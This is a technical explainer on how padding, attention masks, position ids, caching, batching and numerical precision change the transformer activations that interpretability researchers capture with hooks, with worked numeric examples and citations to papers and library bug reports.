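# How padding, position ids, caching, batching, attention kernels and numerical precision alter captured transformer activations

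## What does a hook capture, and which captures should match?

Activation extraction means recording a language model's activations, the vectors it computes internally while processing a text. Interpretability researchers study activations to learn what information a model represents and where. One common tool is the probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from an activation. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, lists probes for truthfulness, deception and high-stakes conversations, and notes that some probes now run in production as misuse monitors.

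Researchers usually identify an activation by its model, text, layer and token. The recorded values also depend on how the software batched the text, how it numbered the tokens, whether it reused cached results and which GPU kernels it ran. Some of these choices should make no difference, while others change what the model computes. When two recordings disagree, a researcher therefore first has to know whether they should match.

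### A short prompt on its way through a model

A tokenizer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with an integer from the model's vocabulary. The prompt "Time flies", an example from Raschka's *kv cache*, has two tokens. Suppose the model processes it in the same pass as a four-token text. The GPU takes both as one rectangular batch, so the software adds two filler tokens, called padding, to the left or right of the shorter text.

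The model also receives an attention mask and position ids with the tokens. The attention mask holds a 1 for each real token and a 0 for each filler token, so that the model can ignore the filler. For "Time flies" padded on the left, the mask is 0, 0, 1, 1. The *Glossary* in the documentation for Hugging Face's Transformers library gives an example with two sentences of 8 and 19 tokens. The shorter sentence is padded with eleven zeros on the right, and its mask is eight ones followed by eleven zeros. The position ids are integers that give each token's place in its sequence, which is the model's only information about word order. "Time" should have position 0 and "flies" position 1, regardless of padding.

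The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of *d* numbers. From here on the batch has the shape [2, 4, *d*], for two texts, four columns and *d* numbers in each column. Some models, such as GPT-2, then add a learned vector for the position. Others, such as Qwen3, use rotary position embeddings, which rotate vectors inside each attention layer by an angle that depends on the position id.

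What follows is a stack of layers, each with an attention block and an MLP block. In the account of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, every token position carries a running vector, the residual stream, and each block adds its output to it. For position *i* in one layer,

$$x_i^{mid} = x_i + \sum_{h} \sum_{j \le i} a^h_{ij}\, x_j W^h_{OV}$$

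$$x_i^{out} = x_i^{mid} + g(x_i^{mid} W_{in})\, W_{out}$$

The first line is the attention block. Each attention head *h* uses a learned matrix to transform the vector at each position *j*, up to and including *i*, into a "value", then sums the values with weights *a*. The weights come from comparing a "query" computed at *i* with a "key" computed at each *j*, and a softmax makes them positive and add up to one. The second line is the MLP block, which multiplies the vector by one learned matrix, applies a nonlinear function *g* and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. Modern models also normalise the vector before each block. The equations leave out this step, which uses only the numbers at that position.

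A hook is code that a researcher attaches to a point in this computation. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, a forward hook runs each time a module has computed its output, and receives the module, its input and its output. A hook can also return a new output to replace the old one, but an extraction hook only copies. Attached to a whole layer, it copies the residual stream after that layer, with shape [2, 4, *d*]. Attached to the attention block alone, it copies only the block's output before it is added to the stream. Both copies have the same shape, so the stored file doesn't show which one it holds.

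The copy includes the vectors at the filler positions, which belong to no text. The vector for "flies" is in the last column if the padding is on the left and in the second column if it is on the right. Khatri, for example, padded every text on the left to 128 tokens and recorded the residual stream at four depths (after the third block and at 50%, 75% and 100% of the model's depth) and four positions (the last prompt token and the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens).

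During generation, the model first processes the whole prompt in a pass called the prefill. Suppose this pass makes "fast" the most likely next token. In the decode phase, the model processes one new token per text at a time, so the next pass contains only "fast". Attention still needs the keys and values of "Time" and "flies", which it reads from the KV cache. This cache stores one key and one value for each earlier token in every attention layer. A hook now returns a tensor of shape [2, 1, *d*]. The new token also needs the right position id. The library code quoted in *How the KV Cache Works in HuggingFace Transformers* (jifengwu2k, 2026) by default counts on from the number of tokens already in the cache, which gives "fast" position 2 when there is no padding.

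A GPU runs each of these steps with a kernel, a program for one operation such as a matrix multiplication. The same operation often has several kernels. For example, eager attention computes and stores the full table of attention weights, while fused attention computes the weights in tiles without storing the full table.

### Equalities that hold in exact arithmetic

A causal decoder is a model in which each token's activations can depend only on that token and the tokens before it. If computers did not round, an ordinary causal decoder would satisfy five equalities.

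Each row of a batch is independent of the other rows, because attention sums over positions within one text, and the normalisation and the MLP work on one position at a time. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) checked this on transformer text classifiers in *Same Text, Different Prediction*. When they swapped the other texts in a batch and kept its shape fixed, the target text's scores stayed identical to the last bit.

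Some mixture-of-experts models break this equality by design. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single MLP with several parallel ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Many implementations cap the number of tokens an expert will take. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues, 2023) notes that tokens from different texts may then compete for the same places, so a text's output can depend on the rest of its batch, though the same batch always gives the same output. In the pseudocode in *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025), each expert keeps the γ*Nk*/*E* tokens with the highest router scores, where *N* is the number of tokens in the pass, *k* the number of experts per token, *E* the number of experts and γ a capacity factor. With 64 tokens, two experts per token, eight experts and γ = 1, each expert keeps 16 tokens. A token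 that loses its place doesn't receive that expert's contribution, which changes its residual stream.

Other designs allocate expert capacity differently. *OpenMoE* (2024) describes a model in which later tokens are more likely to be dropped. If a text opens with many line breaks and one expert attracts line breaks, that expert fills up and drops whatever the router sends it afterwards. *Mixture of Tokens* (2023) goes further and merges tokens that stand at the same position in different texts before an expert processes them. Not all mixture-of-experts models are exceptions, though. *MegaBlocks* (2022) reports that validation loss fell by 0.26 for a model that dropped no tokens and by 0.15 for one with a capacity factor of 1. This is a good reason to build models without dropping, and the rows are independent again in those models.

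Padding, too, should have no effect if the mask and the positions are right. The mask gives every padding token an attention weight of exactly zero, so its vector adds nothing to the sum. Kasa and colleagues state sufficient conditions for left padding as a theorem. The position rule must be unaffected when all tokens shift by the same amount, the mask must exclude padding from every attention and pooling step, and the researcher must read the output at the same real token. Cache offsets must follow one consistent numbering, and nothing else may depend on a token's column. Numbering the real tokens from zero is also safe. Padding does have an effect when the software indexes a learned position table by column. "Time flies" then has positions 2 and 3 in a batch four columns wide but 8 and 9 in a batch ten columns wide, so the model receives two different inputs. The vectors at the padding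 positions themselves may take any value, and a comparison should leave them out.

Later tokens do not affect earlier ones. In the first layer, the sum for position *i* stops at *i*, so the vector there is the same whatever comes afterwards. The second layer starts from these unchanged vectors and also stops at *i*, and the same holds for each layer above. Encoder models such as BERT lack this property because they attend in both directions. The Soft MoE layer that Puigcerver and colleagues propose, and test mainly on images, also lacks it because it feeds each expert weighted averages of all the tokens in a sequence. Routing by highest score can break the property too, since a later token may take an earlier token's place.

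A cached pass should therefore match a recomputed one. Hugging Face's *Caching* explains that once the model has processed a token, later tokens don't change its representation, so the stored keys and values are the same ones that a fresh pass over "Time flies fast" would compute. For the passes to match, the new token must have the position id it would have in the full pass, and the mask must cover both the cached tokens and the new one. Capacity limits also interfere with the match, because the number of places in the formula above depends on *N*. Each expert has one place in a decode step over four texts, but 16 in a pass over 64 tokens. Some caches also discard old tokens to save memory, and these match a full pass only if the model's own attention has the same limited window.

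Finally, all exact attention kernels, meaning those that don't skip or approximate any part of the attention, give the same result because they evaluate the same formula. The output is a sum of values, each multiplied by the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of those exponentials. A fused kernel can accumulate both sums tile by tile, so it reaches the same result without storing the full table of scores.

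Real machines round, so the order of additions affects the last digits. PyTorch's developers therefore do not guarantee bitwise identical results for mathematically identical computations. Run-to-run determinism means that the same inputs in the same shapes give the same bits each time. Batch invariance means that a row gives the same bits whatever the batch size. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) reports that, in a test on Qwen3-4B, a batched run repeated exactly, but changing the batch size from 1 to 8 changed the scores. A researcher who runs a script twice and gets identical files has therefore shown only run-to-run determinism. Willison (2025) quotes a post by the company Thinking Machines, which argues that the outputs of commercial services vary mainly because the load, and with it the batch size, varies.

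### Measures of mismatch

Let *a* be the vector from one extraction run and *b* the vector for the same text, layer and position from another. The maximum absolute difference is the largest gap in any coordinate. The relative L2 distance, ‖*a* − *b*‖ / ‖*a*‖, is the length of the difference divided by the length of *a*. Cosine similarity, *a*·*b* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖), is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

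The vector *a* = (2, 1, 2) has length 3. Its difference from *b* = (2.2, 0.9, 1.8) has entries of size 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 and therefore length 0.3, so the relative L2 distance is 0.3/3 = 0.1. The dot product is 8.9 and *b* has length 2.982, so the cosine similarity is 8.9/(3 × 2.982) = 0.995. The table adds two vectors that point in exactly the same direction as *a*.

| Vector compared with *a* = (2, 1, 2) | Maximum absolute difference | Relative L2 distance | Cosine similarity |
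|---|---|---|---|
| (2.2, 0.9, 1.8) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.995 |
| (2.2, 1.1, 2.2) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| (4, 2, 4) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Cosine similarity does not detect changes in a vector's length, even a doubling. It is also insensitive to small changes in direction. A difference at right angles to *a* with relative size ε lowers the cosine by only about ε²/2, so a relative distance of 0.01 still gives a cosine of 0.99995. A reported cosine similarity above 0.999 therefore does not establish that two captures match closely.

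Maximum absolute difference does not account for scale. A difference of 0.2 is large in a vector with entries near 1 and trivial in one with entries in the thousands, and residual streams typically contain a few very large entries. Relative L2 distance corrects for scale, but it depends on which vector supplies the denominator. With (4, 2, 4) as the first vector, the value in the last row of the table would be 0.5. Relative L2 distance also depends on where the hook sits. *Accuracy is not compatibility* (2026) traces a numerical discrepancy in the genomic model Evo 2 through the first block's addition to the residual stream. The discrepancy's absolute size stayed the same, but its relative size grew by a factor of 12.5 to 13.4 because the addition largely cancelled the block's output and left a much shorter vector.

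Activation changes with equal relative L2 distances can also have very different effects on a model. In the Evo 2 experiment, adding that discrepancy to the residual stream severely degraded the model, giving a mean loss of 1.2488. Five random changes of the same length, to within 1%, barely affected it, giving losses of about 0.50.

The share of bitwise-identical rows is the fraction of texts whose activation vectors match in every bit. This is the strictest test, since one changed bit fails a row, but it doesn't measure how large the differences are. To measure differences at that scale, Khatri also uses the ULP distance, which counts the representable fp32 numbers between two entries.

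Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), which Khatri takes from Kornblith and colleagues (2019), compares the arrangement of two sets of points. Put the vectors of each run into a matrix with one row per text, subtract the mean of each column, and call the results *A* and *B*. Then

$$CKA = \frac{\lVert B^{T} A \rVert_F^2}{\lVert A^{T} A \rVert_F \; \lVert B^{T} B \rVert_F}$$

where the subscript *F* marks the square root of the sum of squared entries. The value lies between 0 and 1. It stays at 1 if one run is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other, which makes CKA useful for comparing different models and rather forgiving for comparing two runs of the same one. A probe with fixed weights would notice a rotation at once.

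### Three kinds of mismatch

The remedy for a mismatch depends on its cause, and the size of the mismatch doesn't identify the cause. Kasa and colleagues call a change structural if it affects how the software prepares the token ids, masks, position ids and padding, and numerical if it affects how the software runs the model on those inputs.

An input error makes the model compute a different function of the text. Examples are a mask that lets the model attend to padding, and a position id shifted by two in a model whose position table makes the shift matter. The resulting mismatch would remain even if the arithmetic were exact.

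A rounding difference arises in the second part and would vanish in exact arithmetic. Because this definition is about the cause, a rounding difference can be large. Khatri found that values in Gemma-3-4B exceeded the largest number that fp16 can hold, after which most of the stored activations were NaN (not a number). A rounding difference can also depend on the other texts in the batch. Kasa and colleagues describe a form of 8-bit integer execution that computes one scaling factor for the whole batch, so the content of the other texts affects how coarsely the software rounds the target's activations. The factor would cancel in exact arithmetic, so this is still a rounding difference.

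The outputs of capacity-limited mixture-of-experts layers depend on the batch even in exact arithmetic, and this dependence is not a bug. For these models, it is best to treat the batch's composition as part of the input and hold it fixed.

Text divergence can occur only when the model generates. Suppose that "fast" and "by" have almost equal scores after "Time flies". A rounding difference or an input error may then change which token is chosen, so that one run continues with "fast" and the other with "by". From that token on, the runs process different text. Their activations therefore differ as those of any two sentences would, and the distance between them no longer measures numerical noise. For this reason, Khatri compares the tokens of the two runs before interpreting the distance between their activations.

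## How do padding and attention masks change an activation?

A padding token passes through every layer like any other token. The attention mask only prevents other positions from attending to it. If the mask fails, padding tokens contribute to the vectors of real tokens, and the hook records the result without an error or warning.

### How a mask removes a key

The softmax computes each key's weight by dividing the exponential of its score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. To remove a key, the software adds a very negative number, such as −10,000, to its score before the softmax.

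Suppose three real keys score 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so their weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Now suppose two padding tokens, each with a score of 1, come before the text. With the mask, their scores drop to −9,999 and their exponentials round to zero, so the weights on the real keys don't change. Without the mask, the two padding tokens add 2.718 each, raising the sum to 16.544.

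| Key | Score | Weight with pads masked | Weight with pads visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real token 1 | 2 | 0.665 | 0.447 |
| Real token 2 | 1 | 0.245 | 0.164 |
| Real token 3 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.060 |
| Pad 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.164 |
| Pad 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.164 |

The two pads together take 0.329 of the attention. The weight on every real token is multiplied by 0.671, so the proportions among the real tokens don't change. Eight pads with a score of 1 would take 0.662 of the attention, and 128 would take 0.969. Pads in a real model can score much higher or lower than 1, and a head whose query matches the pad's key poorly loses very little attention to them.

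The added number must be negative enough to bring a pad's attention weight to zero. In fp32, an exponential rounds to zero once its exponent falls below about −104, so adding −10,000 gives a weight of exactly zero for any ordinary score. Adding only −5 would leave the two pads with 0.3% of the attention. Some code replaces the score instead of adding to it. TransformerLens, a library that places hooks throughout a model, sets every blocked score to minus infinity, as shown in the attention code listed in *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/abstract_attention.py* (2026). It first combines the causal and padding rules, so that a query may read a key only if the key is no later than the query and the padding mask has a 1 in the key's column.

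### From the weights to the stored vector

Let *o* be the output a head should have, *p* the total weight on the pads and *v* the weighted average of the pads' values. With the pads visible, the head's output becomes

$$o' = (1 - p)\,o + p\,v$$

The error is therefore *p*(*v* − *o*). It depends on how much attention goes to the pads and how far their values are from the head's output without padding.

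In a small example with a single head, the three real keys have the values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and both pads have the value (0, −1). The correct output is (0.755, 0.335), but the output with visible pads is (0.507, −0.104). If the residual stream is (4, 2) before the attention block, it should be (4.755, 2.335) afterwards, but visible pads make it (4.507, 1.896). The relative L2 distance from the correct activation is 0.61 for a hook on the attention block and 0.10 for a hook on the residual stream. The absolute error is the same at both hooks, but the relative distance is smaller in the residual stream because its vector is longer.

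The MLP at that position then receives the altered vector, and the next layer computes queries, keys and values from it. Later tokens attend to those keys and values, so the error reaches them from earlier real tokens as well as from the pads.

Without an attention mask, the padding side determines which real tokens can attend to padding. In a causal decoder, left padding comes before every real token, so all of them can attend to it. Right padding comes after the text, where the causal rule already hides it, so leaving out the mask doesn't change the real tokens' activations, at least in exact arithmetic. An encoder such as BERT needs the mask whichever side is padded. Decoders still need left padding for generation, because right padding would put filler between the prompt and its continuation.

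### Ways a mask goes wrong

The simplest mistake is to pass the token ids to the model without the attention mask. Hugging Face's *Troubleshoot* calls this a silent error and illustrates it with a batch of two texts, one with six tokens and one with a single token and five pads. The short text produces the same output as it does on its own only when the mask is passed too. The tokenizer creates a mask by default, but if the mask isn't passed, the model doesn't create one to cover the padding. According to the documentation, this is because some models have no padding token and some users want the model to attend to padding.

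If no attention mask is passed, the model treats every token as real. VanRoy (2022), in *Do automatically generated attention masks ignore padding?*, found in BERT's source code that a missing mask becomes a mask of all ones. A reply in the same discussion adds that most models have no information about which id stands for padding, so they couldn't build the right mask anyway.

Other software tries to infer the mask from the ids, which fails when the padding id has a second meaning, as it often does. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, most large language models come without a padding token, and its example for Mistral-7B reuses the end-of-sequence token. Suppose that token has id 9 and a row contains 9, 9, 5, 9, 7, representing two pads, a word, a real end marker and another word. The correct mask is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. A rule that masks every 9 gives 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and hides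 the real marker from the word after it. When the padding and end-of-sequence ids are the same, the generation code in Transformers prints a warning instead of trying to infer the mask.

Masking only the unbroken run of padding tokens at the start would handle that row correctly. But if the beginning-of-sequence token doubles as the padding token, this rule would also mask the real beginning-of-sequence token at the start of a text. In TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), the call that computes the mask therefore also passes on whether the text begins with a beginning-of-sequence token.

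In the same code, the wrapper around the model infers a mask from the ids only if the tokenizer's padding side is left or a KV cache is in use. Otherwise it uses no mask unless the researcher supplies one. This is harmless for right-padded prompts in a causal decoder. But if a researcher tokenizes the texts elsewhere, pads them on the left, and passes only the ids to a model whose own tokenizer is still set to pad on the right, the wrapper builds no mask and every real token can attend to the pads.

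A library can apply an attention mask incorrectly even when the researcher's inputs are correct. *In Llama4 fix wrongly inverted causal attention mask when using SDPA implementation*, a correction to the Transformers code, fixed one such bug. The mask held floating-point numbers, with zero for "may attend" and the lowest possible number for "may not attend". The software converted these to true and false, turning zero into false and every other number into true. In PyTorch's attention function, false means "may not attend", so the conversion swapped the permitted and forbidden positions. The developer who fixed the bug suspected that nobody had tested this attention variant thoroughly.

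A circuit-tracer user's report may involve a similar fault. *Circuit-Tracer*, by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, presents the library as a tool for finding the internal features responsible for a model's output and connecting them into a graph. The user ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a replacement component for its first layer, and found that a batch of prompts gave different results from the same prompts run one at a time. The user had worked around the same problem in TransformerLens, for left padding, with a proposed change to that library's code, but the mismatch returned inside circuit-tracer's model wrapper. The user asked whether the wrapper changed the padding or the mask, but the report gives no cause or fix for circuit-tracer. The report is weak evidence of a masking fault, because batching prompts changes the batch size as well as the padding, and rounding alone can produce a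 small mismatch.

Comparing activations between libraries is no better as a test. TransformerLens has a newer interface whose activations match those of the Hugging Face model. Its older interface, by default, folds the normalisation parameters into neighbouring matrices and centres some weights, so the two interfaces can record different residual streams even from text without padding. Padded and unpadded captures should therefore come from the same interface.

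When padding alone changes a model's output, the cause may be something other than the attention mask. In *Different model.generate() predictions between batched and unbatched/padded token inputs*, a user of the OPT models passed masks and still got different text. The user ran the same prompt twice in a batch of one, with and without the padding that longer prompts had required. One run continued with "Open the microwave door" and the other with "Put the food in the microwave". The code didn't set a padding side, and Transformers tokenizers pad on the right by default, so the model may have been generating after padding tokens. The run also used fp16, and the discussion doesn't settle the cause. Another possibility is shifted position ids, which explained a similar complaint about GPT-2 by wangkuiyi in *Padding to the left of the inputs, GPT2LMHeadModel gives different answer*. A stranger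 case is a *Bug Report* on Gemma 4, in which one particular padding length corrupted the output.

### When a pad takes the first place

Many models expect a special beginning-of-sequence token in front of the text. TransformerLens adds one by default, even for models trained without it, on the grounds that attention heads tend to use the first position "as a resting state". A head's attention weights must add up to one, so it has to put its attention somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant.

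In a causal decoder, the beginning token normally comes first and can attend only to itself, so its vector is the same in every text. If left padding is not masked, the beginning token also attends to the pads before it, and its vector depends on them. Heads that would have attended mainly to the beginning token may attend to a pad instead, whose value the model never learned to use in that way. This can affect a text even if none of its words has much to do with padding. The opposite mistake is an inferred mask that hides the beginning token along with the padding, so that the first word takes its place as the first visible token.

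In models with rotary position embeddings, identical pads at the start of a row keep identical vectors through every layer. Rotary embeddings rotate queries and keys but not values, so the pads have identical values in the first layer. Each pad can attend only to pads, and a weighted average of identical values is that same value, so the pads' vectors are still identical after that layer. The same argument applies to every later layer. Adding pads therefore increases *p* in the formula above but leaves *v* unchanged.

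### What visible padding does to ten models

In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when models attend to padding. They put 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 128 padding tokens before each prompt and deliberately used a mask that marked them all as real tokens, which simulates a masking error. The experiment did not test correctly masked padding, so it is not an argument against ordinary batching.

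The ten models were instruction-tuned members of three families: four from Llama (Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Llama 3 and 3.1 with 8 billion), two from Gemma (2 and 7 billion) and four from Qwen (1.8 and 7 billion, and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion). For each of 128 prompts from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, the researchers took the cosine similarity between the activations with and without padding, averaged it over all layers, and then averaged over the prompts:

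$$\delta_{(k)} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \cos\left(x^l, x^l_{(k)}\right)$$

Here *D* is the set of prompts, *L* the number of layers and *k* the number of pads.

Similarity fell much more in both Llama 2 models, Qwen-1.8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B than in the other six. Himelstein and colleagues suggest that newer Llama models handle visible pads better and smaller Qwen models handle them worse. The results fit that explanation, but ten models from three families aren't enough to show that age or size is the reason. The families also differ in which token they use for padding and in whether that token appeared as real input during training. Averaging over layers doesn't show where in the model the change begins, and cosine similarity doesn't measure changes in an activation's magnitude.

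The group then tested whether padding makes harmful and harmless prompts harder to tell apart. They used 128 harmless prompts from Alpaca and 128 harmful ones from HarmBench, a collection of requests that a safe model should refuse, and computed a silhouette score. This score compares each point's average distance to its own set with its average distance to the other set, and is high when the sets are compact and far apart. The score had no clear relationship to the number of pads, although it fell slightly in most models. In the Gemma models, it fell little, if at all.

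The silhouette score can stay the same even when padding shifts the activations. If padding moved all 256 points by the same vector, the distances between them would not change, and neither would the score. A probe trained on unpadded activations could still misclassify the padded ones, because its decision boundary would not have moved with them.

The test on the refusal direction is more informative. Arditi and colleagues had linked refusal to a single direction in activation space, which researchers find by subtracting the mean activation of harmless prompts from that of harmful ones. Himelstein's group computed this direction with and without padding and measured the cosine similarity between the two. The similarity behaved much as it had for the activations themselves. A shift common to all prompts would cancel in the subtraction, so where the direction changed, padding must have shifted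 harmful and harmless prompts differently on average. A badly masked run therefore yields a different direction, and more careful statistics on the same activations will not recover the right one.

Answer quality also dropped sharply with four or more pads in the two Llama 2 models and Qwen-1.8B. Asked "Are you a human?", the smaller Llama 2 model gave a sensible answer with four pads, an empty one with eight, and a string of unrelated words and symbols with sixteen. This is text divergence, so activations captured on such answers can't be used to measure the effect of padding on a vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, large amounts of visible padding also weakened the refusal of harmful requests.

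### Reading the wrong position under a correct mask

A correct mask protects the vectors of the real tokens, but it has no influence on which column the researcher reads.

Many scripts take the last token's activation with the index −1, which selects the last column. That column holds the last real token under left padding, but under right padding it holds a pad in every row shorter than the longest. For example, when the two tokens of "Time flies" are right-padded to four columns, −1 returns the activation at the second pad. With right padding, the zero-based index of the last real token is the sum of the row's attention mask minus one, here 2 − 1 = 1.

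One Llama 2 user ran an 18-token prompt both alone and padded on the right to 50 columns. At the first token, the first output score was −0.127 alone and −0.124 with padding. In the last column, it was −2.46 alone and −5.67 with padding, but that column holds a real token in the unpadded run and a pad in the padded one, so the difference doesn't measure how padding affects the prompt.

This error can go unnoticed because the activation at a right-hand pad contains information about the text. The mask stops other positions from attending to the pad's key, but the pad's query can still attend to the real tokens before it. The pad's activation therefore varies from text to text, and a probe may well find usable information in it. The probe's accuracy would look plausible even though it was measured on a pad's activation instead of a real token's.

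Default settings can also change which column a token occupies. *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline*, a change to Transformers, makes the text-generation pipeline pad inputs to decoder-only models on the left. Previously, the pipeline followed the tokenizer's default and padded on the right. A hook that reads a fixed column may therefore capture a different token's activation after the upgrade. The same change corrects a check that detected right padding by testing whether the last token had the padding id. In Qwen3, another special token shares that id, 151643, so the check raised false alarms. It now uses the attention mask when one is available.

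Averages over positions need the mask too. A plain mean over all columns gives each pad as much influence as a real token. In a row with 8 real tokens and 11 pads, the pads supply 58% of the mean. The correct version sums only the real vectors and divides by their number:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{\sum_i m_i x_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

where *m* is the mask. With the plain mean, short texts contain more padding than long ones, so two groups of texts can seem to differ merely because of their lengths.

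Left padding can also turn activations into NaN. Under the causal mask, the first position in a left-padded row can attend only to itself, and the padding mask blocks that too. If all its scores are minus infinity, the softmax divides zero by zero and returns NaN. In the next layer, the pad's value is NaN, so a real token's output becomes NaN even if it gives the pad zero weight, because zero times NaN is NaN. *Left padded transformer input with causal mask* describes a PyTorch decoder in which every padded row came out entirely as NaN, and suggests that the cause may be pads with nothing left to attend to.

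Libraries handle fully masked rows in different ways, so they leave different activations at pad positions. TransformerLens replaces NaN attention weights with zeros, so the attention block adds only its constant bias term at those positions. It replaces every NaN weight, so a real token whose scores have overflowed also gets zero attention weights, without any warning. In Transformers, according to *masking utils*, a copy of its masking code, a function for PyTorch versions before 2.5 lets fully masked rows attend to every position. This doesn't change the final result for real tokens, but a pad at the start of a causal model's input then averages over the whole row, including tokens that come after it. Code that overwrites blocked scores with the lowest finite number has a similar effect, because all the scores in a fully masked row become equal and so give equal weights.

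A masked mean can also fail if it multiplies by the mask when padding positions contain NaN, because NaN times zero is still NaN. The code has to select the real positions before summing.

Upgrading the library may also change the activations in the pad columns. A user of distilgpt2, a small version of GPT-2, left-padded a three-token text to twelve columns and ran it before and after upgrading Transformers. The vectors for the three real tokens were the same to the printed precision, but the first entry of the first pad's vector went from −0.135 to −0.051. The user's classifier took the whole output, including the pads, and its scores for the same text changed.

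## When do position ids matter?

A correct attention mask stops real tokens from attending to padding, but it doesn't set their position ids. If the software counts padding when it assigns those ids, every real token in a left-padded row gets one that is too high. In GPT-2, this changes the computation from the first layer on. In models with rotary embeddings, now the most common kind, it changes the queries and keys but almost nothing else.

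### Two ways to number a padded row

When a three-token text has two pads on its left, the software can assign position ids by counting columns from the start of the row or by subtracting one from the running total of the attention mask.

| | Pad | Pad | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Column number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Cumulative sum of the mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
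| Cumulative sum minus one | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Numbering by column gives the real tokens positions 2, 3 and 4. The cumulative sum minus one gives them 0, 1 and 2, as if there were no padding. Code usually replaces the −1 at the pads with 0 or 1, and neither value affects the real tokens as long as the mask hides the pads. With right padding, both methods give the real tokens the same ids.

Subtracting 1 from the cumulative sum is easy to forget. A comment under raphael-sch's script *Training and position_ids with left padding* proposes the cumulative sum alone, which starts every text at position 1. Padded and unpadded captures then match each other, but in a model like GPT-2 neither matches a capture whose positions start at 0.

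Hugging Face's Transformers library has used both methods. Its generate function computes the ids from the mask, because batched generation relies on left padding. When a script calls the model's forward function directly without position ids, the model numbers the columns instead. According to *Remove unnecessary `view`s of `position_ids`*, a 2023 code change, the default ids form a tensor of shape (1, sequence length). The whole batch shares this row, so the ids can't reflect different amounts of padding. After a 2024 change, *BC 4.37 -> 4.38 for Llama family, memory and speed*, the default was still a count that ignored the mask. A user in the discussion *Batch generation with GPT2* noticed that this affects training, which calls the forward function directly, as most extraction scripts do.

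The two methods also appear to coexist in recent versions. The library code that jifengwu2k quoted in 2026 counts columns by default when the cache is empty. The *Bug Report* on Gemma 4, which covers Transformers 5.13.1 and 5.14.1, includes a script that computes the cumulative sum minus one, raises negative values to zero and passes the result to the forward function. According to a comment in the script, generate uses the same convention. An extraction script should likewise pass explicit ids, whatever version is installed.

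### Learned position tables

GPT-2 adds a learned vector *p*ₜ at position *t*, so shifting the position ids by Δ changes the residual stream before the first attention block by *p*ₜ₊Δ − *p*ₜ.

The shift then enters the attention scores. Leaving out normalisation and scaling, let *e* be a token's embedding and *M* the product of the query and key matrices. The score between tokens at positions *a* and *b* is

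$$(e_a + p_a)^T M (e_b + p_b) = e_a^T M e_b + e_a^T M p_b + p_a^T M e_b + p_a^T M p_b$$

Only the first term does not depend on positions. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* that the changes in the other three terms almost never cancel exactly.

In the GPT-2 case that wangkuiyi reported, the model continued the prompt "Hello, my dog is cute" with a sentence about a puppy. When four pads were added to the left of the prompt, with a correct mask but no position ids, the model repeated the word "hello" instead.

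Zhang and colleagues measured the effect in four models with learned position tables, two sizes of GPT-2 and two of GPT-Neo. Each model read 512 sequences of 512 tokens, once with positions 0 to 511 and once with all positions raised by 16, 64 or 256. They inserted no padding, so only the position ids differed. The largest change in a first-layer attention score ranged from 0.42 to 1.19 times the largest score. The shift changed the most likely next token at 14.0% to 87.4% of positions, depending on the model, the shift and the kind of text. For these models, using column numbers as position ids under left padding is a serious input error.

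### Why rotary scores depend only on distance

Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) change the queries and keys in each attention layer and add nothing to the residual stream. The model splits every query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair *n* rotates by θₙ = base^(−2*n*/*d*) radians per position, where *d* is the number of coordinates in each head's query and the base is often 10,000. The first pair, *n* = 0, rotates by one radian per position, and later pairs rotate more slowly.

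For one pair, let *R*(α) be the rotation by the angle α:

$$R(\alpha) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\alpha & -\sin\alpha \\ \sin\alpha & \cos\alpha \end{pmatrix}$$

The pair's contribution to the score between a query *q* at position *i* and a key *k* at position *j* is

$$(R(i\theta)\,q)^T (R(j\theta)\,k) = q^T R(i\theta)^T R(j\theta)\, k = q^T R((j-i)\theta)\, k$$

The last step holds because the transpose of a rotation turns by the same angle in the opposite direction. Turning back by *i*θ and forward by *j*θ is the same as turning by (*j* − *i*)θ. For example, the top-left entry of the product is cos *i*θ cos *j*θ + sin *i*θ sin *j*θ = cos((*j* − *i*)θ). Adding Δ to both positions leaves *j* − *i* unchanged, so the full score, which is the sum over all pairs, doesn't change either.

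Suppose a key and a query both equal (1, 0) before a rotation of one radian per position.

| Position of key | Position of query | Rotated key | Rotated query | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (0.540, 0.841) | 0.540 |
| 2 | 3 | (−0.416, 0.909) | (−0.990, 0.141) | 0.540 |

The query and key vectors both change, but their dot product stays the same. Equal scores give equal attention weights, and RoPE doesn't rotate the values, so the attention block's output is also the same. The next layer therefore receives an unchanged residual stream, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer.

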